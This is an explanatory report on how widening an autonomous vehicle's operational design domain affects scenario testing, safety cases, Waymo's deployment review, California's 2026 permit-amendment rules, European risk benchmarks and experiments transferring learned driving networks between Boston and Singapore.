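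Adding one road or weather condition to the ODD can affect many tests. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), engineers at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, offer an illustrative scheme of 21 driving behaviours: eight for highways, eight for city streets and five for freight hubs. They combine each behaviour with the conditions in the ODD to get families of test scenarios. For example, the smallest gap a truck may accept when changing lanes grows in rain, at night and in fog.

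Under this scheme, heavy rain at night would give a city robotaxi up to eight new families of scenarios, one for each behaviour it already has. Freeways would add eight behaviours, each of which needs its own families for the weather and light already in the ODD. A new kind of road can therefore add many more families than a new kind of weather, even if each is a single line in the permit.

### How fast the combinations multiply

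Suppose ten factors describe a scenario, including rain, light, speed and traffic density, and engineers divide each into five levels. This gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. The number that a new condition adds depends on how it enters the description:

- Heavy rain at night fills in one missing pair of levels. It can occur with every setting of the other eight factors, so it adds 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations.
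- Snow, as a sixth level of precipitation, adds 5⁹, or 1,953,125.
- An eleventh factor with five levels multiplies the total by five, to 48,828,125.

Engineers can avoid this growth by covering only combinations of a few factors at a time. With pairwise coverage, every pair of levels from two different factors appears in at least one test. Rain and light have five levels each, which makes 25 pairs, so engineers need at least 25 tests. The number stays small because each test covers 45 pairs at once, one for each possible pairing of the ten factors. Adding a sixth level of rain raises the lower bound to 30 tests, while adding an eleventh factor leaves it at 25.

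The minimum is not always attainable, but a simple argument gives an upper limit on the number of tests needed. A random test contains a particular pair of levels with probability 1/25, so N random tests all miss it with probability (24/25)^N. Ten factors have 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of levels, so a random set of N tests misses 1,125 × (24/25)^N pairs on average. At 173 tests this average falls below one, so at least one set of that size must miss none. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of factors, reaching 178 tests for eleven factors and 208 for twenty.

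The same reasoning applies to larger groups of factors. In each range in the table, the lower figure is the fewest tests that could be enough, and the upper figure is a number that can certainly be enough.

| What the tests cover | Ten factors | Eleven factors |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 25 to 173 | 25 to 178 |
| Every combination of three | 125 to 1,198 | 125 to 1,237 |
| Every combination of six | 15,625 to about 234,000 | 15,625 to about 247,000 |
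| Every combination of all factors | 9,765,625 | 48,828,125 |

An additional factor therefore either multiplies the work by five or adds a few per cent to it, depending on how many factors must combine to cause a failure.

### Whether small combinations are enough for learned perception

The evidence for testing small combinations comes from conventional software. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined failure reports from several fields and found that most failures took one or two conditions to trigger, and none took more than six. One explanation is that such faults are often in a branch of the program that runs only when certain conditions hold, and programmers seldom write branches that depend on many conditions at once.

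A perception network's output depends on the whole image rather than on separate code branches for rain and darkness, so it may miss a pedestrian only for a certain combination of wet asphalt, headlamp angle, coat colour and distance. Koopman and Fratrik warn that combinations can have dangerous effects even after engineers have dealt with each factor separately. Physical reasoning gives some support for pairwise testing, though. Rain and darkness both reduce contrast, so a network that performs poorly when they are combined will probably do so in a pairwise test.

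A single test per pair is also weak evidence when failures are random. If a network misses 1% of pedestrians in heavy rain at night, one test has a 1% chance of revealing the problem. Engineers would need 299 varied encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Pairwise coverage takes at least 25 tests, so with 299 encounters for each, the minimum rises to 7,475 encounters.

Testers must also choose which levels of rain and light to test, although both vary continuously. A vehicle that passes at 5 mm and 10 mm of rain an hour should also cope with 7 mm if its behaviour changes smoothly between those levels. Betschinske and colleagues report that behaviour does not always change smoothly, and that a survey of the field found no method for ensuring that it does. Pairwise testing can find failures in a new condition with relatively few tests, but passing them all gives little information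 about how rare the remaining failures are.

Another approach is to calculate how many scenarios would replace the distance driven in a statistical road test. Amersbach and Winner (2019) did this in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, and the result was about ten times their estimate of how many scenarios a developer could feasibly simulate. They suggest that faster computers and other methods of reducing the work can narrow this gap. They also mention the lack of representative scenario catalogues and of good enough simulation models for sensors, which more computing power won't solve.

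The distance formula has no term for the breadth of the ODD, so a number derived from it does not account for that breadth either. Adding heavy rain at night would change which scenarios to simulate more than how many. Betschinske and colleagues similarly object that converting scenarios into miles gives a number of tests without specifying which ones to run. The developer still needs a catalogue of scenarios and some reason to think it is complete.

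### Finding scenarios that nobody has listed

Engineers can measure how well recorded scenarios cover the ODD they have described. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes metrics for this that rely on descriptive tags attached to each scenario. However, if the database lacks a kind of scenario for which no tag exists, the score will not fall.

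Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, approach the problem through the coupon collector's problem, a classic puzzle about how many packets a person must buy to complete a set of cards. Each recorded scenario is a packet and each scenario type a card. Suppose there are N equally likely types. When k of them are still missing, the next recording shows a new one with probability k/N, so the wait is N/k recordings on average. Adding up all the waits gives

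N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For 100 types this comes to about 519 recordings. The first 50 types take only 69 of them, while the last type takes 100. For 200 types the total is about 1,176, so doubling the number of types slightly more than doubles the number of recordings.

Real scenario types are not equally common. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all scenarios, the expected number of recordings is

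∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

The product approximates the chance that every type has appeared after x recordings. It stays near zero until x is large enough to give the rarest type a reasonable chance of appearing, and by then the common types have usually appeared many times. The result therefore depends mostly on the rarest types and hardly at all on how many common ones there are.

Hauer and colleagues use this as a rule for when to stop collecting data. They suppose that one type with a certain frequency is still missing, and simulate how many recordings it takes to have a 95% chance of seeing every type, including that one. They show the method on three invented lists of types. If the missing type makes up one scenario in a thousand, they need 2,991 recordings with a list of 15 highway types and 3,001 with a list of 45. The zero-failure rule gives almost the same answer, since −ln(0.05)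 divided by 0.001 is 2,996. With a list of 30 city types, they need 46,007 recordings, because half of those types are rarer than the supposed missing one, with frequencies between one and five in ten thousand.

Later work with recorded traffic seems to contradict the finding that the number of types hardly matters. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to categorise three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles from drone recordings of German motorways. They repeated the calculation for coarser and finer catalogues.

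| Categories in use | Scenes needed if a missing type makes up 1 in 1,000 | Scenes needed if it makes up 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The two results are compatible because the rarest category determines the total in both columns. In the middle column, the network divides the same traffic more finely, which makes some categories very rare, as in the invented city list. In the right-hand column, the supposed missing type is the rarest of all, so the number of categories no longer makes a difference. Roßberg and colleagues instead read the middle column as evidence that more categories require more data. The figures are approximate, because the team ran far fewer simulations than it needed to meet its own precision target and had balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the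 right were about equally common.

The experiment also shows that the number of scenario types is partly the analyst's choice. If there are too few types, very different scenes are grouped together, but adding types requires more recordings. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable measure for choosing the number, so two developers with identical vehicles and roads could reach different conclusions about whether their data are complete.

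For a new condition, then, the frequency of its scenarios matters more than their number. As with test miles, developers need fewer scenes if they seek the condition out. If rainy nights make up 2% of driving, and a dangerous scenario occurs in one of every thousand rainy-night scenes, a developer would need about 150,000 scenes from ordinary driving to have a 95% chance of recording it, but only about 3,000 from rainy nights. Developers can do this only for conditions they know to look for. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios, however complete the flatland catalogue becomes.

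### The heavy tail and what remains unseen

Hauer's stopping rule limits how common any single missing type can be, but not how many types are missing. Koopman's heavy-tail argument is about the number of missing types. If dangerous surprises come from a great many types, each extremely rare, a developer can keep fixing the ones it encounters and barely reduce the total.

In each of two imaginary cities, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles. The first city has ten types of surprise, each occurring once every 100,000 miles. The second has 10,000 types, each occurring once every 100 million miles. A developer drives a million miles in each city, meets about 100 surprises in each, and fixes every type it has met. In the first city, it has almost certainly seen all ten types, so hardly any danger is left. In the second, it has fixed only about 100 of the 10,000 types, so the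 car still meets a surprise about every 10,100 miles.

The developer can tell the two cities apart by looking for repeats. A statistical estimate named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing puts the probability that the next observation will be of an unseen type at

number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

In the first city, each type has appeared about ten times and almost none has appeared just once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 99 of the 100 surprises are the only one of their type, so the estimate is 99%. Engineers can apply the same method to a whole catalogue of scenarios. If 12 types appear only once among 50,000 recordings, the chance that the next recording shows a new type is about one in 4,000.

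The estimate holds only for driving like that in the record. If the record includes no rainy nights, the estimate doesn't apply to them, and the developer must start a new count for that condition. It also gives all surprises equal weight, although a very rare type may be the one that kills somebody.

A heavy tail of surprises weakens the case for attributing the work of assurance to the ODD's breadth alone. Even if the second city were a small district in permanent sunshine, its developer would still be finding new surprises after millions of miles, and would find them faster with more cars. How heavy the tail is in a given ODD is an empirical question. A developer could help answer it by publishing, for each condition, how many of its recorded surprises had occurred before.

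### Validating one small sub-domain at a time

Some engineers propose dividing a large combined domain into pieces small enough to test thoroughly. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, call these pieces micro-ODDs and demonstrate one with a simulated shunting locomotive in a Munich rail yard. The locomotive moves from one track to another in clear weather, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Plain cubes with edges of 0.5 to 3 metres replace people, animals and wagons as obstacles, because the driving software only has to establish whether something is in the way. Each of eight variations of the task was run once with each of six cube sizes and once with no cube, for a total of 56 test runs.

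Even this tiny domain exposed several faults. The software recognised small cubes but lost track of those with edges of 2 metres or more. Its map described 1.5 km of track with only 27 points, so on curves the locomotive stopped for objects on the neighbouring track. When nothing was in the way, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there. The engineers could trace these faults easily, since neither bad weather nor other traffic could have caused them.

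Schäfer and Cichon also see the method as a starting point for road vehicles, though they tested it only on the locomotive. Dividing a domain doesn't by itself reduce the number of combinations, since ten factors with five levels each still produce 9,765,625 uniform pieces. But it lets engineers validate the useful pieces first and keep the vehicle out of the rest. To add heavy rain at night, they then validate the pieces that contain it, and the evidence for the others remains valid as long as the software has not changed.

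Hauer and colleagues mention, as a general rule of software testing, that failures are more likely at the edges of the blocks into which testers divide the inputs. ASAM, an association that develops standards for automotive simulation and testing, wants test coverage to include the borders of an ODD. Dividing an ODD into sub-domains creates many more boundaries inside its outer border. For example, three levels of rain, two of light and three kinds of road give 18 sub-domains. If each factor is ordered so that only neighbouring levels meet, there are 33 boundaries where a single factor changes by one step. A fourth kind of road at the end of the sequence adds six sub-domains and 13 boundaries.

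None of the locomotive's 56 runs included a change of weather or light. A robotaxi may drive through several such changes in one trip, and the effects of one sub-domain persist into the next. When the rain stops, the lens is still wet and the road still reflects headlights. The car also has to identify which sub-domain it is in, and may switch back and forth between two sets of rules when rainfall fluctuates around the limit that separates them.

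Developers can let neighbouring sub-domains overlap, so that the car has passed the tests for heavy rain before the rain becomes heavy. This requires extra tests on both sides of each boundary. Overlap suits gradual changes such as dusk, but a car that drives out of a dry tunnel into a cloudburst crosses the whole overlap within a second.

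## What must be reopened in the safety case and the approval

Test miles and scenario results can justify a release only if they are connected in an argument, called the safety case. Other industries developed the method, often after disasters, as Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues recount in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). A developer that widens an ODD has to work out which parts of its old argument still hold. Its managers, and in many places a regulator, then have to approve the result.

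### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim about the vehicle, such as "System avoids pedestrians" (Koopman, 2021). The argument is the reasoning for why the claim is true, in this case that the vehicle detects people and manoeuvres around them. Tests, analyses and simulations are the evidence. A claim this broad depends on narrower claims, for instance that the cameras can detect people in the dark and that the brakes respond in time. Each narrower claim has its own argument and evidence.

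Most arguments also rely on assumptions. Suppose tests show that a robotaxi reliably detects pedestrians 50 metres away. The tests support the claim that it can stop in time, provided it never exceeds 35 mph and the road is not icy. If the developer later lets the car drive at 65 mph, the test results are still correct but no longer support the claim. Anyone who reviews an old case for a wider domain therefore has to check its assumptions as well as its evidence.

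### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It doesn't prescribe a design process or a technology. The current third edition, from March 2023, extended the standard to trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard defines a safety case as showing that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", so a case for city streets does not cover freeways until its authors extend it.

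UL's standard *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers the car and any infrastructure, services and support processes on which safety depends. For a robotaxi, these could include remote staff and roadside crews, so adding freeways may affect claims about tow trucks as well as cameras.

UL 4600 provides long lists of prompts, many about unusual conditions, to help teams cover the ODD. The lists are deliberately incomplete, and each team has to add whatever matters for its own vehicle and domain. Teams may leave out topics that do not apply, such as trams in a city that has none. When the ODD grows, they have to revisit those topics, because they may matter in the new domain. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the standard also has a framework for defining and measuring coverage.

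A safety case also has to deal with surprises, including times when the vehicle is outside its ODD. Developers monitor these partly through safety performance indicators, which are measured during operation. In a 2020 presentation, Edge Case Research, which helped produce UL 4600, said the indicators should show whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected.

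Suppose a safety case assumes that a roadside crew will reach 95% of stranded cars within 15 minutes, and the developer records the actual times. If the share reached in time falls to 80% after the service adds freeways, the assumption is false, and every claim that depends on it needs to be reviewed, even if nobody has been hurt.

Under UL 4600, the creator of a safety case sets the acceptable level of risk and, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out, is responsible for defining what "safe" means. But the standard highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole system, which favours a limit on average risk over a separate limit for each condition. The choice between the two can change the test distance for a new condition from millions of miles to billions.

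### Adding freeways to a small safety case

An imaginary robotaxi drives on city streets at up to 35 mph. Its developer wants to add freeways, where it will drive at up to 65 mph. The table shows what happens to six claims from the old safety case and adds two that the new case needs.

| Claim | Status after freeways are added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The car yields to pedestrians at crossings | Survives | The city streets have not changed |
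| The car notices when a sensor or computer fails | Survives | Fault detection does not depend on the road |
| The car sees obstacles in time to stop | Needs new evidence | It must see much further ahead |
| A roadside crew soon reaches a stranded car | Needs new evidence | The crew must use ramps and work beside fast traffic |
| The average risk over the ODD is acceptable | Needs new evidence | The mix of driving and the human benchmark both change |
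| After a failure, the car stops safely | Needs a new argument and new evidence | The old argument assumed slow traffic behind |
| The car merges and exits safely | New | City streets had no freeway ramps |
| The car switches correctly between street and freeway driving | New | The ODD now has an internal boundary |

With the same reaction time and wet-road braking as in the rainy-night example, the car needs about 120 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 38 metres from 35 mph. The claim that the car detects obstacles in time, and the argument for it, can stay as written, but the old detection tests cover less than a third of the distance the car now needs.

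The claim that the car can stop safely after a failure needs more work. In the city, a car with a failed computer can brake to a halt in its lane because drivers behind it are going slowly enough to stop too. On a freeway they need about three times the distance, and a vehicle that hits the stationary car at 65 mph carries almost three and a half times the energy it would at 35 mph. The developer therefore has to show that the car can still reach the shoulder or an exit after a failure. If it can't do this with one sensor missing, the engineers have to add a backup sensor that the city case didn't require.

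The two surviving claims remain valid only if the software stays the same. If engineers retrain the perception network to see 120 metres ahead, they have to repeat the pedestrian tests on the old streets. They can often keep the argument for an old claim, but they need new test results to support it.

Adding a suburb with similar streets would affect far less of the safety case. The developer would check its existing assumptions against local traffic speeds, road markings and crew response times, but it would need no new argument for stopping after a failure and no claims about ramps. In general, a larger service area mostly requires checking that existing assumptions still hold, whereas more varied driving conditions add claims and can undermine existing arguments.

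### The twelve criteria in Waymo's review

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company performs the same review before it deploys safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces a new vehicle platform. What the reviewers examine depends on the context, meaning the vehicle configuration, ODD, locations and fleet size. Favarò and colleagues set out the twelve review criteria in their 2025 paper, and eight of them refer explicitly to context.

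| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | How scope enters |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Causes of hazards in the vehicle, its behaviour and the service | Context influences which analyses staff choose |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | No explicit reference to context |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes a measurable check | Context influences the type and number of requirements |
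| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others cause, compared with a reference model | No explicit reference, but pass scores differ between groups of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers | Context, including fleet size, informs the judgement of residual risk |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Context and fleet size affect the target rates |
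| Rules of the road | Compliance with the traffic law that applies | No explicit reference, but the applicable law depends on location |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets depend on context |
| High severity | Situations with a high potential for injury, including undiscovered ones | Context can add requirements for particular behaviours |
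| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible result | The rating depends on context |
| Risk management | Risks from missing or poorly covered requirements | Likelihood, severity and benchmarks depend on context |
| Field safety | Hazards that appear while the fleet is operating | No explicit reference to context |

Adding freeways could reopen decisions that Waymo had already made. Suppose a software bug delays detection by a fifth of a second. In that time the car travels about 3 metres at 35 mph and almost 6 metres at 65 mph. Engineers who accepted the bug on city streets would have to rate it again. The criterion for impeded progress also includes a check on cars that stop near high-speed routes, which hardly matters in a domain without such routes.

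Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Its leaders weigh them together because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet fully quantify the combined risk of such a complex system. No criterion formally outranks the others, but a single event can still be decisive, and some have blocked a deployment or restricted one already under way.

Waymo's staff set or reconfirm the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after seeing the results. If they change a criterion to cover a broader release, they must also revisit its target. The paper leaves out the numbers, and even the frequency above which a type of high-injury scenario gets priority appears only as "X%". Outsiders can therefore learn that Waymo reconsiders its target for stranded cars when the context changes, but not whether freeways made the target stricter.

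Aurora, a self-driving truck company, has published the structure and topics of its safety case, which Favarò and colleagues cite. Outsiders can use such a framework to look for missing claims. Waymo's paper is more useful for understanding how a company judges a particular release and who decides. An outsider would also need the underlying evidence to find out whether adding freeways weakened a safety case.

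### Old data and the discovery of new dangers

For each release, Waymo's reviewers combine tests of the new configuration with data from earlier approved configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". The collision prediction, for example, uses crashes and near misses from past operations as well as from testing. The scope of the new capabilities can affect how much the reviewers rely on each kind of data and how confident they are in the prediction.

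This practice is far less strict than the zero-failure rule, which would restart the count with every release. It is also more plausible, because a small software update seldom changes everything a car does. But somebody has to decide which old data remain relevant, and the paper gives no numerical test for that. Ten million miles on city streets provide considerable evidence about how the next release will treat cyclists there but little about how it will merge at 65 mph, even if the two releases share most of their software.

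One of Waymo's criteria addresses dangers that nobody has listed. Staff assess how well they have covered the foreseeable situations with high injury potential, how the car performs in them, and how confident they can be that few such situations remain undiscovered. One indicator is the rate at which they find new ones. A falling rate suggests that the list is nearing completion, by the same logic as the Good-Turing estimate.

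The rate of new high-injury situations needs to be calculated separately for each new condition. Suppose a test fleet drives 1.9 million miles on city streets and finds two new high-injury situations, then drives 100,000 miles on freeways and finds six. The combined rate is four per million miles, which might look reassuring, but the freeway rate is 60 per million. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo organises this assessment by type of conflict, which would help to separate a merging conflict from a pedestrian crossing the road but might not separate a pedestrian in fog from one in clear air.

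### Four controls at approval

Approval at Waymo is more than a yes or a no. The safety board also decides how the company may use the release, and it has four ways to limit the risk:

- **ODD attributes.** The board can leave a new condition, such as denser fog, out of the approved scope until it has more confidence in the car's performance there.
- **Phased rollout.** Waymo can introduce the release to part of the fleet in each location, with extra monitoring to see whether the car performs as predicted.
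- **Maximum mileage.** A limit on the fleet's total distance also limits how much harm a mistaken prediction could cause.
- **Mileage per location.** The board can allow fewer miles where it is less certain about the surroundings.

The split of mileage between cities matters because one ODD can contain quite different cities. Suppose a company plans to drive a total of 10 million miles across two of them. It expects 0.2 serious crashes per million miles in City A. City B is rainier and new to the company, and the rate there could be as high as 1 per million. If the company splits the mileage equally, it should expect up to six serious crashes. If it drives 9 million miles in City A and 1 million in City B, the upper figure drops to 2.8, even though the car is no better at driving in rain.

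These controls move some of the assurance effort from before the launch to after it. A small deployment in City B produces evidence that the company can use to justify more mileage there. This makes expansion possible without hundreds of millions of test miles, but it exposes the public to the uncertainty while the evidence accumulates. The method also depends on monitoring that detects problems before the fleet grows, and it reveals frequent problems, such as cars stopping in the wrong place, better than rare ones, such as fatal crashes.

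### What California requires when a domain changes

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require a safety case for every permit. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has only encouraged companies to submit voluntary self-assessments. NHTSA neither approves these nor comments on them, and companies have tended to send high-level descriptions, according to the law firm Covington's client alert, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

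The rules for commercial service are in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A company that already has a permit must apply to amend it before making any of seven changes:

- It changes or adds a level of driving automation.
- It adds a type of road.
- It raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph.
- It adds territory.
- It removes a restriction, such as one that excludes fog.
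- It adds a make or model of vehicle.
- It changes the days or hours of operation.

Most of these concern the variety of conditions, and one concerns the service area. Fleet mileage is not on the list. A company may describe its expected fleet size in the safety case, but a larger fleet does not by itself require an amendment. Neither does a new software release, regardless of the size of the neural network. California therefore requires amendments mostly when a company widens the range of conditions it operates in, while at Waymo a software update alone is enough to start a review.

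The speed threshold shows that a legal trigger can miss a change that matters to the engineering. A company could raise its maximum speed from 35 to 50 mph without needing an amendment on that ground, although the stopping distance on a wet road would nearly double, from about 38 to 74 metres. Similarly, if a broad permit set no limit on fog, a decision to drive in denser fog would be left to the company's own review.

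For an amendment, the company must submit an updated safety case supported by road tests or simulation. It must also drive at least 25,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain", half the 50,000 it needs to apply for a first permit. Vehicles limited to 25 mph need 10,000 miles in either case. A heavy truck needs 250,000 miles for an amendment, of which up to 200,000 may be driven in other states.

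The 25,000-mile minimum is the same whether a company adds one suburb or both freeways and snow. It is also too short to show that the car crashes as rarely as human drivers do. Under the zero-failure rule, 25,000 miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that the car crashes no more than about once every 8,300 miles. In the figures that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. The minimum also does not specify how many miles to drive in each condition. If a company drives its 25,000 miles in ordinary proportions and 2% of its driving is on rainy nights, it will drive only 500 miles on rainy nights.

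The mileage can reveal gross faults and unsuitable maps, but nearly all the argument for safety has to come from the safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists 14 core topics for the safety case, including the ODD, validation tests, remote staff, incident response and cooperation with the emergency services. The validation material may explain how the company's tests cover both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. The case must also present evidence on what the rules call artificial intelligence safety. Before a company tests its vehicles on public roads in an intended ODD, it must test them under controlled conditions that simulate that ODD.

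The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies submit a description of how their evidence supports the safety case, rather than all the evidence, because the evidence can be highly technical and voluminous. Companies also choose and explain the standards they followed, because the department recognises that no single standard covers everything. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts.

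To approve the application, the department must be satisfied that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the rules don't define that term. A company that adds freeways therefore knows how many miles it must drive but has no numerical limit for risk.

The DMV can also restrict a permit after granting it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that under the earlier rules, the DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke the permit. It can now reduce the fleet in an area, narrow the ODD, shorten operating hours or require a person in the vehicle. These powers closely resemble the controls that Waymo's safety board uses. If the DMV doubts a company's evidence for freeway driving, it can bar the company's vehicles from freeways and let the city service continue.

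### Europe's comparison with a careful driver

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 covers Level 4 systems, and UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the wording of the two regulations.

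Both regulations require manufacturers to show that a system is free of unreasonable risk. California's rules leave that term undefined, but these regulations define it as a risk that is higher overall than the risk with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark, the careful and competent human driver. If a manufacturer adds heavy rain at night, the relevant comparison would be with a careful driver facing the same conditions, who would slow down or perhaps stay at home.

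A careful-driver benchmark is harder to meet than the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average, the zero-failure rule would require twice the test distance. A developer would also have to estimate careful drivers' crash rate separately for each new condition, but police records rarely show how careful a driver was.

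The phrase "overall level of risk" seems to allow an average over the whole domain, which could hide poor performance in a rare condition. UN Regulation 157 partly guards against this because it also refers to reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Its benchmark for preventability is a competent human driver, so a manufacturer has to consider individual situations as well as the average. Each new type of road adds its own preventable collisions, such as those that happen when another car cuts in at a ramp.

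Nolte and colleagues object that neither regulation defines "safety" or "risk". Engineers usually accept that some risk remains, while lawyers and the public may understand "safe" to mean free from danger. A manufacturer and an authority can therefore agree that a car must be safe in fog and still disagree about the evidence. Nolte and colleagues recommend explicit definitions, partly because developers have to balance safety against mobility. For example, a taxi that stayed parked in fog would avoid most collisions but be of little use.

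### Who judges the case

Waymo's staff write the company's safety case, set its targets and decide whether each release meets them. The obvious criticism is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. In a 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson and accept that safety cases are naturally prone to confirmation bias, and that many people suspect companies of writing them after the fact to show off favourable results.

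UL 4600 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains that it requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* also reports that the assessor can be an employee. The assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and whether readers can trace each claim to its support. Experts from the development team do the deeper technical assessment, and the developer need not show the case to anyone outside the company.

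Waymo seeks independence by dividing the work among different people inside the company. A team led by certified safety experts wrote the safety case, and none of its members had developed or carried out the methods they describe. Other specialists, including those responsible for the methods, then check that the description is accurate. Another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues argue that this arrangement combines independence with detailed knowledge of how Waymo works, and that publishing the method invites criticism from outside.

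The separation should catch some mistakes. An engineer who designed a simulator may overlook its weakness in rain, and a colleague with no stake in it is more likely to notice. But everyone involved works for a company that benefits when a new city or freeway opens. The company's 2021 proposal to the federal government also called for manufacturers to certify their own safety cases as a first step.

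Widening a domain strengthens the argument for outside assessment, because the safety case then depends heavily on judgements about old evidence. In the calculation by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who is 80% confident that a new city is no more dangerous, rather than 99%, needs about 150 million more test miles. A developer that sets its own percentage has a strong reason to choose a high one. An outside assessor might also choose badly, but would not save any driving by being optimistic.

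Outside assessors need enough technical knowledge to question the developer's engineers and enough access to see more than a summary. They may have to repeat part of their work each time the ODD grows, which takes time and money. During the consultation on California's rules, commenters worried that third parties would see confidential material, and the DMV replied that contracts would protect it. The final rules allow the department to bring in outside experts but do not require it to, so it may review an application to add freeways using only its own staff.

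## Experiments on moving learned drivers to new places and weather

A safety case for a wider domain usually assumes that the vehicle will drive about as well there as it did before. Researchers can test this assumption by training a driving network in one place and measuring its errors in another. The results bear both on adapting the system, which means changing it until it performs well in the new domain, and on demonstrating its safety, which means collecting enough evidence that it does. Even if a network needed no changes in a new city, a developer that relied on road testing alone would still need 275 million death-free miles there to demonstrate its safety.

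Good transfer can also make the demonstration easier, because it supports the belief that the new city is no more dangerous, which the calculation by Zhao and colleagues depends on. But the experiment supports that belief only if it measures something close to crash risk, and many transfer studies mainly measure how far a planned path strays from the one a human drove.

### From one city to another

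Several of these studies use nuScenes, a public set of about 15 hours of recorded driving in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. As *CityGen* (2026) points out, the standard procedure trains and tests networks on both cities, so it doesn't show how a network would perform in a city it wasn't trained on.

In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data from one of the two cities and tested them on data from the other. The networks turn camera images into a planned path for the next three seconds. The researchers measured the average distance between each planned path and the human driver's, and how often the planned path would hit another vehicle. The table shows their results for one of the networks, SparseDrive, after they retrained it on various amounts of data from the new city.

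| Local data used | Boston to Singapore: error | Collisions | Singapore to Boston: error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 m | 0.174% | 1.014 m | 0.241% |
| Random 5% | 0.891 m | 0.198% | 0.767 m | 0.215% |
| Random 15% | 0.823 m | 0.185% | 0.711 m | 0.175% |
| All | 0.544 m | 0.114% | 0.671 m | 0.122% |

Retraining on all the local data, only a few hours of driving, cut the error by 40% in Singapore and by a third in Boston. Retraining on the first 15% gave most of that improvement in Boston but less than a quarter of it in Singapore, so the hours needed depend on the direction of the move. They also depend on the network, since the error of another network, VAD, fell only from 1.245 to 1.193 metres in Singapore after retraining on all the local data.

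Yasarla and colleagues reduce the amount of local data needed by adding a statistical model that estimates how uncertain the planned path is in each scene, then retraining on the most uncertain scenes. Retraining on 15% of the Singapore data this way reduced SparseDrive's error to 0.561 metres, almost as low as ordinary retraining on all of it.

The collision figures are much weaker evidence. In Singapore, the collision rate rose after retraining on a little local data, but the rise could easily be due to chance. The whole validation set has only about 6,000 samples from both cities, and a rate of 0.2% would be about a dozen samples. An experiment can have enough samples to measure path errors but far too few to measure crash risk.

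*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a similar test of SparseDrive, trained only on Boston data. Its average error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate was 0.01% in Boston, 0.10% in Queenstown and 0.51% in Holland Village. A single figure for Singapore would hide the difference between those two districts.

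The network then adapted during the test, which recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost accuracy. This could save a developer some retraining, but it would make safety harder to demonstrate, because the network on the road would no longer be exactly the one in the approved release.

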